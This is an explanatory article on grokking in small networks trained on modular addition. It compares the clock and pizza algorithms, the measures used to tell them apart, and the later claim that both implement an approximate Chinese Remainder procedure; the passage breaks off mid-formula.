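# Which algorithm a neural network groks when several generalizing solutions fit the data

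## Modular addition, grokking and the two senses in which several solutions can fit

Grokking is when a neural network fits its training examples early but generalizes to held-out examples only much later, often abruptly. Much of the research on it uses modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks use p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Small networks can learn this task perfectly, and their size lets researchers work out how they compute their answers. Networks with the same perfect score can use different methods. Why a network learns one method rather than another is a narrow question about toy systems, but it is also a test case for how much the result of training depends on the course training took.

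### The task and the network

Addition modulo p has p² possible questions, because each of the two inputs can be any whole number from 0 to p−1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a network that adds modulo 113, which makes 12,769 questions. They trained it on 30% of these, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 gives the answer, 37. A network that has only memorized its training pairs has no basis for answering 37 if this pair was not among them, and a random guess among 113 answers is right less than 1% of the time.

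The network receives each number as a separate symbol, or token, with no built-in size or relation to its neighbours. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared the task to a Sudoku in *Grokking*, the paper that named the phenomenon, because the network has to fill in the blanks in a partly completed table. They also pointed out that suitably renaming the symbols turns the multiplication table modulo 97 (leaving out zero) into the addition table modulo 96, so the two tasks are the same for the network.

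A network of this kind has four parts. The embedding is a table that assigns each token a list of numbers, 128 of them in Nanda and colleagues' network, which can be pictured as the token's position in a space with that many dimensions. These positions are random at the start, and training moves them. Attention then combines the lists for the two inputs into one, in proportions that can depend on the inputs. Some networks in this literature have no attention, or hold it fixed, and add the two lists together. Next comes a layer of hidden neurons, 512 in Nanda and colleagues' network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is negative, a rule called ReLU. A last set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer. The network's answer is the candidate with the highest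 logit.

A much simpler network is enough. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 24 neurons and no attention layers to add modulo 67.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each of which lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the logits fit the right answers on the training pairs. Most experiments add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights during training and so favours solutions with smaller weights. At Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by a thousandth at every step. A weight that does not help reduce the loss therefore shrinks by nearly two thirds in a thousand steps, and only weights that do help stay large.

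The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of its data. If two runs have the same task, architecture and training settings but different seeds, any difference in the solutions they reach is due to chance. Many experiments on this question therefore train the same network repeatedly with different seeds.

### How grokking came to light

A team at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident nearly five years ago. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference that they "got lucky" by being forgetful. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) says that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments on addition running for days when they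 had meant to run them for hours. Either way, when the researchers came back, networks that had memorized their examples and failed on everything else were getting new sums right. The team took the name from the novelist Robert Heinlein's word for understanding something so thoroughly that one becomes part of it.

The best-known graph from Power and colleagues shows a network learning division modulo 97 from half of the table. Accuracy on the training half is close to perfect before step 1,000. Accuracy on the other half barely improves until about step 100,000 and approaches perfection near step 1,000,000. Practitioners would normally have stopped training long before then, because a network that does well on its training data and badly on everything else seems to have finished learning without generalizing.

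The length of the wait depends on how much data the network has. For a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, the same team found that when the training set held 25–30% of the entries, removing one more percent of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together, so there was no grokking.

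Weight decay also matters, though how much is less settled. In Power and colleagues' tests on the permutation table, networks with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalize as networks with most of the other adjustments they tried. Nanda and colleagues reported that their networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other form of regularization (the general term for pressures towards simpler solutions). Yet the network in the famous division graph had no weight decay. The two results may be compatible, because Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted 40,000 steps and the division network had barely begun to generalize at 100,000. According to Pearce and colleagues, a network only memorizes with too little weight decay, groks with more, generalizes straight away with more still, and learns nothing with too much.

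Later work found grokking outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules. They also eliminated it from the arithmetic-like tasks where it first appeared, so the delay comes from the training setup and is not a fixed property of the task. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found delayed generalization of five grammatical phenomena during the pre-training of language models. Experimenters who need a yes-or-no criterion for grokking choose one themselves. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, count a run as grokking if it fits every training example and its test accuracy first passes 95% at least 500 epochs (passes through the training data) later.

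### Numbers on a circle

When Power's team plotted the network's internal representations of the numbers in two dimensions, the numbers formed a circle, even though nobody had programmed the network to treat them as wrapping around. Most of the solutions researchers have since decoded start from such a circle, but the type of circle varies.

Twelve tokens, numbered 0 to 11, can be placed on a clock face with token 0 at the top. In the simplest arrangement, token 1 sits at one o'clock, token 2 at two o'clock, and so on, once round the face. Each token can also be placed five hours after the one before, so that token 1 sits at five o'clock, token 2 at ten, token 3 at three and token 4 at eight. This sequence goes round the face five times before it lands on the top again, and it puts exactly one token at every hour. Adding the positions of two tokens still gives the position of their sum modulo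 12. For example, tokens 1 and 2 sit at five and ten o'clock, and five plus ten is fifteen hours past the top, which is three o'clock, where token 3 sits.

The frequency k is the number of times the tokens wind around the circle. Token t sits at the angle 2πkt/p, so its coordinates are cos(2πkt/p) and sin(2πkt/p). On a twelve-hour clock face, some frequencies fail because they put different tokens at the same point, as k = 2 does with tokens 0 and 6. If p is prime, no two tokens share a point for any k from 1 to p−1, and most of the experiments use a prime. Frequencies k and p−k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are 56 different circles for p = 113.

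A trained network usually contains several of these circles, each in its own plane of the embedding space. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They trained four more networks with different seeds and found the same kind of computation in each, but each network used a different set of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

One circle is enough in principle, but it separates the right answer poorly from some wrong ones. In these networks, each frequency adds to a candidate's logit an amount proportional to the cosine of the angle between the candidate and the true answer. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 lies almost on top of the right answer and gets 0.998 of the amount the right answer gets. At frequency 35, the same candidate lies nearly opposite and gets −0.990 of that amount, so the sum of the two contributions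 is far lower for the wrong candidate. Other near misses need a third frequency to lower their logits, and with five frequencies the correct answer has a clearly higher logit than all 112 alternatives.

Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to study the long wait before the network generalized. At successive points in training, they measured how well it did using only the parts of its logits that belong to the five final frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training pairs with those parts removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network was memorizing and the final frequencies played no part. It then relied increasingly on the circles until about epoch 9,400, while its accuracy on the test pairs stayed poor. Test accuracy jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers. The generalizing solution was therefore in place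 well before test accuracy rose, and dating the change by test accuracy alone would put it thousands of epochs too late.

### Same answers by different means, or different answers

"Several solutions fit the data" can describe two quite different situations, and discussions of grokking often slide from one to the other.

Sometimes the solutions give the same answer on every possible input and differ only inside the network. The standard example is the clock and pizza algorithms, two ways of adding with the help of a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguished them in *The Clock and the Pizza* and stressed that both reach perfect accuracy and differ only in their internal computation. Modular addition makes this kind of difference unusually clear because there are only 12,769 possible questions, and two networks that answer them all correctly cannot disagree on any. To find the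 difference, a researcher has to look at something other than the answers, such as the weights or the logits. The pizza algorithm's logits, for example, vary with the distance between the two inputs, even though the correct answer still gets the highest logit.

Networks that give the same answers can differ internally in several ways. They may run the same algorithm at different frequencies or spread it over different numbers of neurons. Sager and colleagues distinguish the algorithm, which is the procedure a network computes, from the circuit, which is the set of neurons and weights that carries it out. The algorithms themselves may also differ, as the clock and the pizza do. None of these differences changes an answer while the network is left unmodified, but they can matter once someone deletes neurons or retrains the network on a new task.

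In the other situation, two rules agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. Two of the operations Power and colleagues used can illustrate this. One is x − y. The other is x − y when y is even and x divided by y when y is odd, all modulo 97. If a training set contained only even values of y, both rules would fit it perfectly, but they would give different answers nearly every time y was odd. Power and colleagues did not have this problem because they drew their training examples at random from the whole table. It arises when the training set has a systematic gap, and some experimenters build such ambiguous training sets on purpose.

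Grokking belongs with the behavioural differences. The memorizing and generalizing networks agree on the training pairs but differ on the rest, so a held-out test detects the change. In the standard setup, all networks that answer every held-out pair correctly compute the same function, so the test cannot distinguish them and any remaining differences are internal. Finding that some seeds produce clocks and others pizzas is therefore evidence that training can end in different mechanisms. It does not show that networks with the same training data will behave differently on unseen inputs, which would take an experiment in which their outputs on those inputs could differ.

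Both kinds of difference are discussed as path dependence, the degree to which the final network depends on the details and order of its training as well as on the task and data. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, defines the term by a model's behaviour, but also lists internal representations among the things that might vary from run to run. It gives transitions like grokking as a possible reason for low path dependence, because they can wipe out whatever a network built earlier. Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, care how path-dependent training is because early checks and corrections are more useful if early training settles the outcome.

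## Reading the algorithm from the weights: the clock and the pizza

A network that places tokens on a circle still has to use the positions of two tokens to find the position of their sum. Researchers have decoded two procedures that do this. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs, and the pizza algorithm averages them.

At frequency k, the angle between consecutive tokens is w = 2πk/p, so token a is at angle wa and has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). On an ordinary clock face, p = 12 and k = 1, so w = 30°. If angles run clockwise from the top, the cosine is a token's height above the centre and the sine is its distance to the right.

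The sum 8 + 6, which is 2 modulo 12, can illustrate both algorithms. Token 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and token 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).

### The clock: multiplying coordinates

On a clock face, adding hours means adding angles. Here 240° plus 180° is 420°, which is a full turn and another 60°, and 60° is two o'clock. A network stores coordinates and not angles, however, so it needs a way to get from the coordinates of two points to the coordinates of the point at the summed angle. Two identities from school trigonometry provide one:

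cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 8 and 6, the first line gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5. The second gives (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. The point (0.5, 0.866) is at two o'clock.

The network then has to score every candidate answer c, and a third identity does this:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

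Candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.866, and candidate 8, on the opposite side of the clock face, scores −1. A network can compute these scores easily because each candidate c has fixed values of cos(wc) and sin(wc), which can serve as the weights in an ordinary weighted sum. The previous step is hard because each of its terms multiplies a number from one input by a number from the other, which no weighted sum of the inputs can do.

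Nanda and colleagues, who discovered the algorithm in their network for addition modulo 113, traced part of the multiplication to attention. Attention mixes the two inputs in shares A and 1 − A. Fixed shares would give only a weighted average, but in their network the shares depend on the inputs. A is close to 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), plus a similar term in the sines, where α is a constant. If we write x for cos(wa) and y for cos(wb) and ignore the sine term, mixing x and y in those shares gives (x + y)/2 + α(x − y)², and expanding the square produces the product xy.

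Only two of the network's four attention heads (units that each compute their own shares) multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two have opposite patterns that cancel out, so together they pass on the plain sum of the two embeddings. The hidden neurons therefore have to compute the products for the remaining three frequencies by applying ReLU to a sum, even though this network is the standard example of a clock.

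The evidence that this network computes the identities comes from its weights and from experiments on them. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' combined activity along each pattern for every pair of inputs. For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The identity requires coefficients of opposite sign and equal size, and these have opposite signs and nearly equal sizes. For each of the ten patterns, a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation.

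A good fit might still describe something the network does not use, so they also replaced and deleted parts of its computation. Replacing the network's logits with a sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) lowered its loss on the test pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When they deleted the ten patterns from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal odds. The network therefore depends on these patterns, and most of what the formula leaves out is noise that slightly worsens its predictions.

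### The pizza: averaging and then doubling the angle

To test what happens when attention cannot multiply, Zhong and colleagues trained two networks on addition modulo 59. Model B has ordinary learned attention. Model A has constant attention, so both inputs always get equal weight and the hidden neurons receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings. Model A is the pizza network and Model B is the clock, although one sentence of the paper swaps them. They trained on 80% of all pairs to make training fast, so the study examines which solution a network ends up with, not the long delay of grokking.

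Averaging two points on a circle gives the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. Trigonometry gives its position:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets is a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front sets the distance from the centre and depends only on how far apart the inputs are. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433), which lies at 210° and 0.866 from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, or two o'clock again.

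The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints in opposite directions. These are all the pairs that add up to 2 modulo 12:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 30° | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 30° | 0.866 |
| 3 and 11 | 30° | 0.5 |
| 4 and 10 | none | 0 |
| 5 and 9 | 210° | 0.5 |
| 6 and 8 | 210° | 0.866 |
| 7 and 7 | 210° | 1 |

All seven midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 3 lie on another line, 15° further round. The twelve possible answers give twelve lines, and the points nearest to each line form two thin slices on opposite sides of the disc, hence the name "pizza". Doubling the angle brings the two slices together, since 30° and 210° both double to 60°.

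A network can double an angle without multiplying its inputs. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights add up to an absolute value, because one outputs x when x is positive and the other outputs −x when x is negative. Absolute values are enough because of an approximation:

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree exactly at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. For 8 and 6, subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's coordinates gives 0.75 − 0.433 = 0.317, which stands in for the cosine of the doubled angle. The same subtraction along axes turned by 45° gives 0.612, which stands in for the sine. The point (0.317, 0.612) lies at about 63°, close enough to 60° that two o'clock is the nearest hour by a wide margin.

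The last step is the same as in the clock. The resulting score for candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. With exact doubling, candidate 2 would score 0.866 for 8 + 6, compared with 1 under the clock. Both methods rank the candidates in the same order and so give the same answer, unless the distance is zero.

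Trained networks use many more neurons than this recipe needs, and get a better approximation from them. Zhong and colleagues read one such circuit directly from the weights of a simpler network, which adds the embeddings and has no attention. They found 44 neurons for one of its circles. For a point at angle t on that circle, they multiplied the neurons' outputs by the weights that follow and added up the results. The total was close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a cosine of the doubled angle with a constant shift that the next set of weights can absorb.

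*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how many neurons together double the midpoint's angle in constant-attention networks, which had been unclear. Suppose a neuron responds most when the midpoint lies in direction θ, and not at all when the midpoint is more than 90° away from θ. If its outgoing weights are largest for candidates near the angle 2θ, the neuron contributes a small part of the doubling, like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. With many neurons whose directions θ are spread evenly around the circle, the sum of these contributions approaches an integral. For a midpoint at distance 1 from the circle's centre, the integral equals exactly ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

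In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the outgoing angle was almost exactly twice the incoming angle, and the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They then trained 150 more networks with different seeds. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input side and its output side, as the explanation requires. The errors stayed below 10% for 82% of the circles in those 100 networks.

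### Opposite points and the circles that repair them

The row for 4 and 10 in the table shows the pizza's weakness. Those two tokens sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction to double. All six opposite pairs on this clock face share that midpoint but have different sums, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. The clock avoids this problem by adding angles. For 1 and 7, 30° plus 210° is 240°, which is eight o'clock.

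If p is an odd prime, no two tokens are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and two inputs that differ by 29, the pizza's distance factor at frequency 1 is about 0.027. The right answer still scores highest, but by so little that small errors elsewhere in the network can put a wrong answer ahead. At frequency 2, the same pair has a factor of about 0.999, because doubling the angle between the two tokens brings them almost back together.

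A network with several circles can therefore use some circles to score pairs that others score weakly. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Two tokens that differ by 10 are nearly opposite at frequency 3, where the factor is again 0.027, and their factor at frequency 44 is only 0.13. At frequency 17 it is 0.93, so that circle supplies most of the score for such pairs. The clock needs several frequencies only to rule out near misses, but the pizza also needs them because any single circle gives some pairs almost no score.

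Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this with a procedure called circle isolation. They kept only the two dimensions of the embedding that contain one circle, deleted the rest, and ran the otherwise unchanged network. With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With the three main circles, its accuracy rose to either 91.4% or 99.7%, since the paper reports both figures. Model B answered every question correctly with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

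They also found a more specific repair in Model A. Each main circle had a partner at twice its frequency, which they named an accompanying pizza. Two tokens that are 180° apart on the main circle are 360° apart on the partner, which means they sit at the same point, so the partner is at its strongest exactly where the main circle fails. It adds the following amount to the score of candidate c, where w still belongs to the main circle:

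−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

No absolute values are needed here because the embedding already doubles the frequency. On the clock face at frequency 2, tokens 1 and 7 both sit at two o'clock, and so does their midpoint. The minus sign turns this into support for the opposite hour, eight o'clock, which is the right answer to 1 + 7. The pair 1 and 1 has the same midpoint, so it also gets support for 8, which is wrong. But the main circle is at full strength for equal tokens and can outweigh the error.

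The partners contribute little to the fully trained Model A's accuracy. On their own they reach 16.7% accuracy, and removing them lowers the network's accuracy from 100% to 99.7%. Their effect on the logits can be much larger, which makes the two algorithms harder to tell apart.

### Telling a pizza from a clock

The simplest test is to see which formula better fits the logits. Zhong and colleagues isolated each of Model A's three main circles and compared all 205,379 logits (one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer) with both formulas. For each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%.

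A high score for one formula, even 75%, means little until the other has also been tested, because the two share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)) and so each fits the other's output fairly well. On artificial logits, Sager and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 81% of the variance of a perfect pizza, and vice versa. Their own test measures how much the pizza formula adds to a clock fit. It adds 19 percentage points for an artificial pizza, but at most 0.12 points for any network in their main comparison.

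To classify large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures that do not require fitting a formula.

Gradient symmetricity is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of a candidate answer's logit with respect to the two input embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and candidate. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to that embedding raises the logit fastest. If the network only receives the sum of the embeddings, changing either one has the same effect, so the measure is 1. In a clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the coordinates of the other. Differentiating the clock's formula gives a cosine of cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs.

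Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's high score is almost guaranteed, because its constant attention adds the embeddings before any other processing. The measure is more informative for networks with learned attention, which could score high or low. Model B is clearly not symmetric, but its score is also noticeably above the zero of an ideal clock.

Distance irrelevance looks for the pizza's extra factor in the output. Take all input pairs with the same difference a − b, and measure how much the logit of the correct answer varies among them. Average this over all differences, and divide by the variation among all pairs:

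distance irrelevance = (average standard deviation at a fixed difference) / (standard deviation over all pairs)

The result is 0 if the distance between the inputs fully determines the correct logit, as in an ideal pizza, and close to 1 if the distance has nothing to do with it. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as typical of pizzas and 0.4 to 1 as typical of clocks, but use 0.6 as the cutoff when sorting networks into groups.

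This score is undefined for a perfect clock, which would give every correct answer the same logit and make the formula divide zero by zero. A real clock's score therefore reflects its imperfections. For example, after circle isolation, Model B's correct logits varied with the sum a + b, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the scoring step becomes imprecise when some circles are missing.

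When the two measures disagree, *The Clock and the Pizza* uses distance irrelevance to decide whether a network is a pizza, and gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. It also defines the pizza by its pattern of logits rather than by the exact circuit that produces it, because a short proof shows that any weighted sum of the coordinates that treats both inputs alike must contain the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). A network that adds its embeddings first therefore starts with this factor, however it processes the sum afterward.

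The algorithm may not be identifiable from the complete logits. Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their main network, which has constant attention and so cannot multiply its inputs in the attention layer. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%, so by this test the network would count as a clock. When they looked only at the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the result reversed, with 99% for the pizza and 85% for the clock.

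The doubled frequencies explain the difference. Most neurons in this network carry, besides their main frequency, a smaller component at twice that frequency. Yip and colleagues derived its effect on the logits and arrived at the same expression as for the accompanying pizza, up to a constant. Adding it to the main score gives

(|cos(w(a − b)/2)| − λ cos(w(a − b))) · cos(w(a + b − c))

where λ is the relative strength of the second component. With λ at 0.42, the factor in front stays between about 0.42 and 0.72 for every pair and never falls to zero. The dependence on distance mostly cancels out, and what remains looks much like a clock.

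So the network doubles angles as the pizza algorithm does, but its logits are close to those of the clock algorithm. Whether it counts as a pizza or a clock depends on whether the definition refers to the computation or the output. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention run the same algorithm.

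### What a finished network leaves open

All of these studies examine the internals of trained networks. This can establish what a particular network computes, especially when deleting a part has the effect the explanation predicts, but it is much weaker evidence about why training produced that computation.

Zhong and colleagues could tell from the finished Model A that the accompanying pizzas, the partners of its main circles, were nearly useless. They conjectured that the partners form early to cover the weak spots of the main circles, and that weight decay later makes them unimportant. The final weights are equally compatible with partners that never did anything, so the team had to test the idea on a network during training. After 600 epochs, a constant-attention network had a pattern like an accompanying pizza, and removing that circle lowered its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. This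 supports the conjecture that the partners matter more early on, though the evidence is a single run.

The same problem affects the choice between the algorithms. Model B's learned attention could have settled on equal shares for both inputs, which would have made the network work like Model A. Its weights show that this did not happen, but not whether it nearly did or would have with another seed. The obvious explanation for the difference between the two models is that networks multiply when attention makes this possible and average when it does not. Testing this takes many training runs in which only the attention varies, because the effect of attention can't be separated from chance with one network of each kind.

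## Varying the architecture, and the dispute over what changed

Zhong and colleagues added a setting to their network that moves it gradually from constant to learned attention. They trained the network many times at different values of this setting and sorted the results with their two measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The algorithm appeared to change with the setting. A second team has since argued that all these networks run the same algorithm and that the measures reflect a smaller difference.

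### From averaging to multiplying

The setting is the attention rate, α, which runs from 0 to 1. Attention keeps its shares in a matrix M, and Zhong and colleagues replaced M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1, the network has ordinary learned attention. At α = 0, both shares are 1 whatever the inputs, so attention simply adds the inputs together.

Suppose learned attention gives one input a share of 0.9 and the other 0.1. At α = 0.5, the shares become 0.95 and 0.55, and at α = 0.1 they become 0.99 and 0.91. The gap between them shrinks in proportion to α. This matters because the clock algorithm needs shares that vary with the inputs. A network could make up for a low attention rate with larger weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights.

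The task was again addition modulo 59. Each run started from new random weights and lasted 20,000 epochs, and Zhong and colleagues discarded the minority that ended with less than perfect accuracy on the held-out pairs. They drew the attention rate at random for every run. One set of runs used one-layer networks with a width of 128, where width is the number of values representing each token. In another set, the width also varied, from 32 to 512. A third set used networks with two to four layers, each consisting of attention followed by hidden neurons.

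In one-layer networks of width 128, low attention rates gave pizzas and high rates gave clocks. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks, and the boundary between the two was nearly a straight line. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that extra width helps the hidden neurons more than it helps attention, because a wider network has more hidden neurons and longer lists for them to work on, while each attention share is still a single number. This fits the results, but they did not test it separately.

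The direction of the boundary is better supported than its straightness, because Zhong and colleagues located it with logistic regression, which in its basic form always produces a straight boundary. The pattern persisted when they replaced ReLU with a smoother function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign after the inputs.

If the boundary keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with fully learned attention. Zhong and colleagues tested this at width 1024 and, after several attempts, obtained a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a pizza by both measures. A network with fully learned attention therefore doesn't always learn the clock. Zhong and colleagues don't report what the other attempts produced, so it is unclear how common such pizzas are.

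They also followed one network with fully learned attention through training. A pizza-like pattern appeared in its logits early on, then gradually faded. This is probably because small random weights spread attention almost evenly, so a network with learned attention starts training close to the constant-attention design.

### Hybrids and networks without circles

Zhong and colleagues describe the transition between the algorithms as sharp in one place and continuous in another. Some networks near the boundary have intermediate scores, and they suggest that these networks may be hybrids in which some circles work as clocks and others as pizzas. A network could combine the two because each circle contributes to the logits separately. They inferred the hybrids from the scores and did not reverse-engineer one to confirm it.

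A larger group of networks fell outside the comparison altogether. Before sorting networks into clocks and pizzas, Zhong and colleagues checked whether their embeddings contained circles. They took the four directions in which the embedding varies most, called its principal components, and measured how much of each component a wave of a single frequency could account for. They counted a network as circular if the average was at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%, but most networks failed:

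| Layers | Share of networks that were circular |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The boundary between pizzas and clocks therefore applies to about a third of the successful one-layer networks. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the rest as well, the plot became noisier. Some of the non-circular embeddings looked like a line, and others like a Lissajous figure, the looping curve a point traces when it oscillates horizontally at one frequency and vertically at another. The team left the algorithms of these networks for future work.

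McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, attribute the strange shapes to plotting principal components that belong to two different circles. In a network that adds modulo 91, they found that the first two components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle when plotted against each other. The third and fourth both had frequency 8 and also formed a circle. Plotting the first against the third gave a Lissajous figure.

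This accounts for the pictures better than for the percentages, because the circularity test scores each component separately and its result doesn't depend on which components are plotted together. A network fails only if individual components mix several frequencies. But this could happen even if the embedding consists of perfect circles, because principal components cannot separate two circles of equal size and may blend them. The share of networks that lack circles may therefore be well below two thirds, though neither team measured it.

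### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken and colleagues' main claim is that networks with constant attention, learned attention or no attention all carry out the same abstract procedure. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a result in number theory.

The original theorem applies to numbers that split into factors with no common divisor other than 1, as 12 splits into 3 and 4. A number's remainders after division by 3 and by 4 together determine its remainder after division by 12. The sum 8 + 6, for example, leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3 and also by 4. On the clock face, the numbers that leave 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. Only 2 is in both sets, so the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 12. Each of these sets is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the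 same remainder after division by one of the factors.

A single neuron can detect a coset if it uses the right frequency. At frequency 3 on the clock face, tokens 0, 4 and 8 all sit at the top of the circle. The cosine of a token's angle is 1 for these three tokens and zero or less for the other nine, so a ReLU neuron that receives this cosine is active on exactly this coset.

A prime number has no such factors, so nothing on a circle of 13 tokens coincides. At frequency 3, the same neuron now gives these outputs:

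| Tokens | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.89 |
| 5 and 8 | 0.57 |
| 1 and 12 | 0.12 |
| all others | 0 |

The seven tokens with a positive output form an approximate coset. They are scattered along the number line but adjacent on the circle, in the order 12, 8, 4, 0, 9, 5, 1. The neuron responds similarly to these tokens, whereas it would respond identically to the members of a true coset.

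The network then finds the answer that the approximate cosets have in common by adding scores across frequencies. Modulo 13, for example, the answer to 8 + 6 is 1. If the right answer's score at each frequency is set to 1, the wrong candidates 5 and 10 score 0.89 at frequency 3 but −0.75 at frequency 2. Adding the two frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer a score of 2 and every wrong answer at most 0.69. Using more frequencies widens the gap, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p.

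Clocks and pizzas both use this final sum, so McCracken and colleagues see them as implementations of the same algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points, which is the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue.

McCracken and colleagues base their argument on what they call simple neurons, whose input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* of the same frequency. They prove that every simple neuron in the first layer is active on an approximate coset. The proof is short because the definition is broad enough that, as they point out, all sinusoidal neurons satisfy it. The theorem doesn't show that trained networks work this way, because that depends on whether their neurons are simple.

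The team fitted waves to the neurons of trained networks, replaced the neurons with those waves, and checked whether the networks still answered correctly. They did this at ten learning rates and many strengths of weight decay, with ten seeds for each combination. In networks without attention, simple waves could replace the neurons in every layer without loss of accuracy over a wide range of settings. In networks with attention, simple waves were enough only in the first layer. The later layers also needed waves in a + b, the products that the clock algorithm requires.

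The results for composite moduli are harder to interpret. With modulus 66 (2 × 3 × 11), networks of all three types preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. With modulus 91 (7 × 13), networks without attention used all frequencies about equally often over 100,000 runs, as they did with the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues count both results as strong evidence for their account, the second because it suggests that exact and approximate cosets work alike. But the account can accommodate either a preference or the lack of one, so each result gives it only limited support.

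Although the networks share a procedure, their architecture affects how many frequencies they learn. A network with one hidden layer, no attention and no trainable embedding learned neurons for nearly all of the available frequencies. Adding an embedding or another layer made the number much smaller. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Chinese Remainder account, compared the geometry of the inputs to the first layer of hidden neurons, where a clock and a pizza should differ most. Besides constant and learned attention, they trained two designs without attention. One adds the two embeddings, and the other concatenates them, placing the two lists end to end so that each hidden neuron can apply separate weights to each input.

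The team's theorem concerns the phases of simple neurons. If θa and θb are the angles of the two tokens, a simple neuron receives

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ)

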